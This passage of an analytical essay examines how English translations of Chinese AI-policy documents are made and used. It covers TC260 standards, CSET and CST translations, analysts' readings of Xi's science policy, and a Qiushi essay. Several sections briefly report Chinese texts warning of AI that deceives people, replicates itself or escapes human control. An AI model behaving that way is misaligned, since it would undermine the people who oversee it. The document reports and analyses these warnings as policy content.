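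Some of the failures came from worthless sources and would have happened however accurate the translation was. The Pentagon's reports to Congress in 2003 and 2004 cited Hong Kong newspaper stories about a secret Chinese "parasite satellite" that could attach itself to an enemy satellite and destroy it. FBIS had translated the stories for the intelligence agencies. Kulacki traced them to the personal website of a self-described military enthusiast in a small town in Anhui province, who also wrote about a "scaring bow" that would fool fighter aircraft. The case is relevant to proposals to revive FBIS, although a handful of cases from twenty years ago can't show how common such errors were or are.

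### What language models have changed

Machine translation now produces readable English almost for free. In early 2024 this was still debated. The political scientist Jeff Ding, who publishes translations of Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, devoted *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* to an essay by an English-to-Chinese translator. She had given Google Translate and ChatGPT a sentence from a research abstract about "limited evidence" that bilingual children are slower to learn to speak. Both translations implied that the evidence existed, with some limits, whereas in academic English the phrase means that the evidence is too thin to support the conclusion. She compared AI translation to McDonald's, which is cheap and convenient but has not put good restaurants out of business.

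Her judgment of the software's quality is out of date, but this type of error is still worth watching for because the sentence reads smoothly and only the strength of the claim has changed. Long before ChatGPT, a human translator made the same type of error in the satellite report, changing "should" to "will".

By 2026 Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter on China, was publishing articles labeled "Translated by ChatGPT, edited by Sinocism.com". One of them, by Li (2026), is about translation as a source of national power, with each English paragraph placed above the Chinese. The English reads well. Li dates the Rosetta Stone to more than 3,000 years ago, about 800 years too early, and the translation repeats the mistake without comment. A faithful translation should keep the mistake, but a CST editor would probably have added a footnote.

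Researchers have published little on how accurately language models translate Chinese policy documents. The closest tests used other kinds of text and models that newer ones have surpassed. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) tested the translation of technical terms in a general set of sentences. Reasoning models did well from Chinese into English, which the researchers attributed to a better grasp of context.

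*TW-LegalBench* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate Taiwanese legal exam questions into English and into the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland. The AI models that took the exam got about the same average score in each version, so most of the legal content must have survived translation. But in the simplified Chinese version, Claude tended to replace formal legal terms with everyday ones. For the English version, the researchers had given it an official list of court vocabulary. In a regulation, looser wording could blur a distinction like the one between the draft and final versions of China's generative AI rules.

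Software can do some of the checking as well. In *TransLaw* (2025), a system for translating Hong Kong court judgments, one AI agent checks for omissions, invented content and reversed parties, such as "respondent" for "appellant". Another compares the terms with the Hong Kong government's official glossaries. That comparison requires an existing glossary, and in *Building from Scratch* (2025), a project to match legal terms across languages, human experts still review the term pairs that AI agents propose. The glossaries at CSET and CST may therefore be more useful now than when people had to look up each term by hand.

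Finding and keeping the texts has become harder. The Federation of American Scientists reports that China has restricted foreign access to academic databases. Johnston used one of these databases to count how often Chinese authors repeat Xi's phrase, and a scholar outside China might now struggle to do the same. Web pages also disappear, so CSET's archived links are valuable. CFR's observatory could use AI to translate thousands of books only after someone had obtained the paper copies.

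Working out a text's date and importance also takes more than good English. Someone has to notice, for example, that a 2021 article reprints a 2018 speech, or that a newspaper story first appeared on a hobbyist's website. An AI agent could probably do much of this work today, if the evidence is still online and someone thinks to ask.

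## How AI-governance analysts use the translations

Some analysts who cite these translations read Chinese well and could do all of this checking themselves. For them, a translation saves time or provides a ready English rendering of an awkward term. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 report, is a useful example because its footnotes give a source for almost every claim.

The United States and Britain had set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced AI systems, work on standards and cooperate with other governments. China had no such institute, so the paper identified government-linked Chinese bodies that did similar work and recommended five that foreign institutes could approach. These included CAICT, the ministry think tank whose papers CSET translates, and Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards.

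### What the footnotes cite

Many of the footnotes link directly to Chinese web pages, with the authors' own English versions of the titles. The authors use the American projects for particular documents. They cite CSET's translations of two TC260 texts, one on generative AI services and one on machine learning algorithms, and DigiChina's translation of a 2019 draft of an industry alliance's "self-discipline" pledge. They also point readers to a partial translation of one CAICT paper in Ding's ChinAI.

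They also followed DigiChina's Webster in translating 安全 (*ānquán*) as "safety/security". The Chinese word covers both meanings, and they could not always tell which one a Chinese committee meant. CSET had to pick one for its translation of the generative AI text and called it "Basic Safety Requirements", while the official English title has "security". A reader who sees both titles could easily think they refer to different documents.

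The analysts also went back to the original Chinese to resolve other problems. In Chinese AI policy, "control" sometimes means the government's control over how people develop and use AI, and sometimes human control over an AI system. When a CAICT paper warned about losing control, the analysts printed the Chinese sentence in a footnote to show that the paper meant the second sense.

A harder case came from a set of 400,000 test questions for AI models that CAICT developed with the industry alliance. One category covers "appeals for rights" (权利诉求) in a model's answers. The Chinese infographic had two obvious typos, so the authors wondered whether 权利 ("rights") was a third, since it sounds the same as 权力 ("power"). With 权力, the phrase would mean "power-seeking", one of the main things AI safety researchers worry about. The authors kept "rights" because they found Chinese legal scholars using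 the phrase for AI systems that ask humans for rights. An English reader who saw only "appeals for rights" would have had no reason to suspect a typo.

This is one report, and a study of Chinese institutions will rely on those institutions' own websites. Analysts studying other questions may use the translations much more.

### The passage on long-term risks

The report's most interesting use of a CSET translation is of TC260's February 2024 text on generative AI services. The text explains how companies should check their training data and their models' answers for bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and politically unacceptable content. Its general principles also encourage companies to pay attention to "long-term risks" such as AI that deceives people, copies itself or improves itself. They also mention the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or in making chemical and biological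 weapons, but the committee included no tests for either the long-term risks or the misuse.

In May 2024, TC260 published the first draft of a national standard based on this text. The standard would carry more authority, but the draft omitted the text's language on long-term risks.

The report's executive summary places the passage in an "initial draft" of the February text, while the body places it in the February text itself. The body is probably right, because it names the section. The difference matters to anyone judging how seriously the committee took these risks, since cutting a passage before publication is a smaller step than publishing it and then leaving it out of the successor. Readers who don't know Chinese can check CSET's translation of the February text, which came out that April.

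The May draft was harder to check because CSET's English version appeared on December 5, more than a month after the report, which relied on the Chinese text. Until then, English readers had to trust the report about the omission or machine-translate the draft.

The committee more likely dropped the passage on long-term risks between February and May because it wanted a standard companies could test against than because Chinese officials had lost interest in catastrophic risks. The passage gave companies nothing to test. In September 2024 the same committee published a voluntary, general AI Safety Governance Framework that discusses loss of control over advanced AI and easier access to biological and chemical weapons.

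CSET's December 2025 overview of Chinese standards for generative AI gives a quite different impression of the same February text. It notes that the text names more than 30 safety risks, and contrasts familiar ones, such as algorithmic bias, with rules on how a model should answer questions about Chinese politics and history (CSET, 2025). It does not mention deception or self-replication, and concludes overall that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about objectionable content. Most of the requirements do concern content, so CSET's emphasis is fair. The 2024 report was meant to identify possible partners on AI safety, so it made sense for the report to highlight a passage that CSET could leave aside. A reader who knows only one of the two summaries will have a poor idea of the document.

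### When only the draft is public

China finalized the generative AI standard in April 2025 and made it public two months later. CSET was still translating it that December. CSET could not find the final texts of two related standards.

| Text | Chinese version | CSET's translation | Final version, as of December 19, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 text on generative AI services | February 29, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | Already final; basis for the standard below |
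| Draft standard on generative AI services | May 17, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | Public; CSET translating it |
| Draft standard on data labeling | April 3, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | Issued April 2025; CSET had found no public full text |
| Draft standard on training data | April 3, 2024 | November 7, 2025 | Issued April 2025; CSET had found no public full text |

CSET therefore translated the last two drafts about half a year after China had replaced them. The drafts were still the best texts available. According to CSET, China's standards body has become less transparent and often holds back the full text of new generative AI safety standards for months.

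The training-data translation is easy to misuse because of its date. An analyst who finds an English text from November 2025 may well assume that it gives China's current rules, but it translates a proposal from 19 months earlier. Readers could compare the draft of the 2023 generative AI regulation with its final version. In this case, nobody without access to the final text can say whether the committee softened the draft, tightened it or left it unchanged. Analysts can still cite the translation as good evidence of what the committee was considering in the spring of 2024.

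Even a careful paper can blur the difference between a draft and a final text. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says that TC260's published standard on machine learning algorithms recommends robustness and emergency mechanisms for interrupting a system. A footnote adds that the authors could not find the full text of the final version, and cites CSET's translation from February 2023, so the description apparently rests on an earlier version. Someone who quotes the sentence without the footnote will present a draft as the final standard. The paper is more careful with the scholars' draft of an AI law, which it identifies in the main text as the work of legal professors.

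CSET questions how far Chinese companies will follow these standards while they are rushing to develop new models, and even translations of the final texts would not settle this.

### From slogans to intentions

People have also used CST's translations to study the broader question of what China's leaders want from technology. In the best-known attempt, CST's Greer and research assistant Nancy Yu argued in *Foreign Policy* in April 2024 that Xi is betting China's economy on a scientific revolution. *Xi Jinping’s Plan to Save China Through Science* (Greer 2024) quotes that article at length and adds some doubts that the article left out.

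Greer and Yu start with a puzzling shift in China's economic priorities. Western economists had been telling China for years to deal with slow growth by getting households to spend more. The government's annual work report put "expanding domestic demand" first in 2023, but the March 2024 report ranked it below modernizing industry and invigorating the country through science and education. Critics thought this was the wrong remedy for a property bubble and heavy debts.

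Greer and Yu explain this by the leadership's theory of history, in which technology advances in sudden leaps and the countries that leap first become the richest and strongest. The Qing dynasty missed its chance, and foreign powers humiliated China for a century. The Politburo believes that another leap is now beginning, which is what the "new round" slogan in CST's glossary means.

The evidence is of mixed quality. The work report is an official statement of priorities, and Greer and Yu also quote a 2016 speech in which Xi sets out much of the theory himself. They then use Wang Huning's 1991 book on America and the chapter on great powers from the Ministry of State Security's think tank. These two sources add less independent support than they seem to, because CST had translated parts of both and had chosen passages about technology from Wang's book, though Greer and Yu did not hide this.

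Greer acknowledges that the think tank does not speak for the whole system. He also warns against reading the plan as a bet on AI, because Xi's version predates ChatGPT and the leadership usually lists AI alongside fields such as genetics, quantum computing and green energy, without ranking it above them. That was in 2024, and AI may well have become a higher priority since.

Greer's boldest inference concerns the expectation among some Americans that China will be ready for a military conflict by 2027. He points out that nobody can win technological dominance by then, and that the plan works best if China has years of peace. He makes this conditional on officials sharing the think tank's reasoning, but the chapter is still limited evidence because it barely discusses military strategy. A government can plan for a scientific revolution and a war at the same time, and a reader of CASI's textbooks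 would come away with a different view of Chinese priorities. Greer himself says that Chinese writing on traditional security is easy to find.

In *Why Science Dominates China's Political Culture*, an essay for ChinaTalk, Yu argues that Chinese reformers of the 1910s and 1920s turned science into a source of moral authority to replace the Confucian tradition they were attacking. The Party inherited this attitude. In 1986 it launched an expensive research program in fields such as lasers and human spaceflight, although China still lacked much basic infrastructure. Foreign analysts could not see the economic sense in it. Yu sees the program as evidence that the leaders valued scientific achievement for more than its economic returns.

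One of Yu's translations makes the continuity look neater than it is. Yu quotes a Chinese scientific society, founded in 1914, that hoped for "saving the nation with science", and translates Xi's 2022 slogan as "saving the nation with science and education". The slogan is almost certainly 科教兴国, which the *Foreign Policy* article translates with "invigorate". The verb 兴 means to make something thrive, while the verb for "save" is 救, so the 1914 and 2022 phrases are more alike in Yu's English than in the Chinese.

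In *China and the Future of Science* (2026), a speech to American technologists, Greer makes the much stronger claim that the Chinese system always has one overriding goal. Greer says this goal was getting rich from the 1980s through the 2010s and is now to lead humanity through the next scientific and industrial revolution, which everyone from soldiers to state employees must serve.

The best objection to Greer's claim that the Party has a new goal is in his own footnotes. Since the 1980s the Party's formal "Basic Line" has stated that economic construction is the central task, and Xi has not changed it. Greer had argued in *Palladium* that when the Party changes its wording, it has changed its judgment. In the speech, Greer finds a new goal even though the most important phrase has stayed the same.

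Greer answers that Xi has changed what the phrase means by changing the phrases around it. In 2017 Xi stopped defining backward production as the main problem facing Chinese society. In 2022 he gave innovation the "core position" in modernization. In October 2025 the Party ranked a modern industrial system and technological self-reliance as its first two strategic tasks. This is a serious argument, and it shows that technology has moved to the top of the Party's priorities. But the Party uses many phrases, and an interpreter who may set aside the central one has a lot of freedom in choosing among the rest.

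The same evidence fits a simpler reading. The leaders may still want growth and security above all, and think technology is now the best way to get them, especially since American export controls. Greer suggested something similar in 2024, that the push came less from new inventions than from China's economic and geopolitical position. The new Five-Year Plan is also more modest than the speech. It promises annual growth of more than 7% in research spending, and more fields in which China matches or leads the world.

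Greer also cites statistics as a sign of intent. By one ranking of highly cited research, only one of the ten most productive universities is now American, down from six in 2005, and Zhejiang University is first. These figures show that the commitment is real and well funded, but not whether science is the goal or a means to wealth. A government that only wanted to get rich might have built the same laboratories. The difference would become visible if the research stopped contributing to growth, since leaders who wanted growth would presumably move the money elsewhere.

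Yu ended the ChinaTalk essay by asking how much of Xi's science policy is rational calculation and how much is nationalism and faith in science. That question is still a better summary of what the translated texts can support than the speech is.

### A warning in *Qiushi*

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, 青原 (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

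Within five days, jacquesthibs (2026) had paraphrased the warning in English in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the AI-risk forum LessWrong. The post also reported the view of Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. No full English translation seems to have circulated by early December, although one of the five projects may have posted one that got little notice. The essay would be an obvious choice for Interpret under CSIS's published criteria because it appeared in an official journal, made an unusual argument, and came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

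Other Chinese texts on AI risk had reached English readers even faster that autumn. China's minister of state security published an essay on six AI risks one weekend in September, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) had reported it by Monday morning. The same month, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translated a Chinese press report on AI extinction warnings a day after it appeared. That report was about an Axios story on three researchers at Anthropic, which had gone into Chinese and back into English in three days. Because it was about an American story, the report is weak evidence of what anyone in China thinks.

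Newsletters outside the five projects also publish longer texts, sometimes introduced by an AI-policy analyst. Sinification, for example, published Di's essay *China's AI Strategy* in English with an introduction by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The essay urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

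A paraphrase of one sentence from the *Qiushi* essay leaves out a great deal. The sentence is a warning at the end of a paragraph about risks that cross borders, after deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then discusses the gap between rich and poor countries. It says that export controls and exclusive clubs, which it blames on "certain countries", have damaged trust and held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It calls for firm safety limits and AI that always stays under human control, but also for room for industry to experiment, and it never proposes slowing down. Someone hoping for a US-China agreement on dangerous AI would find the full essay less encouraging than the one sentence.

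The wording also needs a translator's note. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take the original term, 智能爆发, more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The stronger translation seems reasonable, but a reader needs the rest of the essay to see why. Shortly before the warning, 青原 describes advanced agents as continuously evolving by themselves, and near the end of the essay calls AI a technology that rapidly iterates on its own.

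The paraphrase also doesn't show how much authority the warning has. *Qiushi* is the Party's theory journal, so an essay published there has more authority than a professor's essay. The essay quotes Xi several times, from a July speech that calls for risk awareness and for keeping AI safe and controllable, but it does not attribute the sentence about human survival to him. This text alone is therefore not enough evidence to write that Xi has warned of human extinction.

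*Qiushi*'s editors apparently stood by the sentence. On November 27 the journal's website ran a shorter version of the essay, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which repeats the warning word for word. It keeps only the part about challenges and drops the complaints about export controls and the proposals for cooperation. The two titles are easy to confuse, and an analyst who translates the shorter version will make *Qiushi* seem more worried about AI and less critical of Washington than the original essay does.
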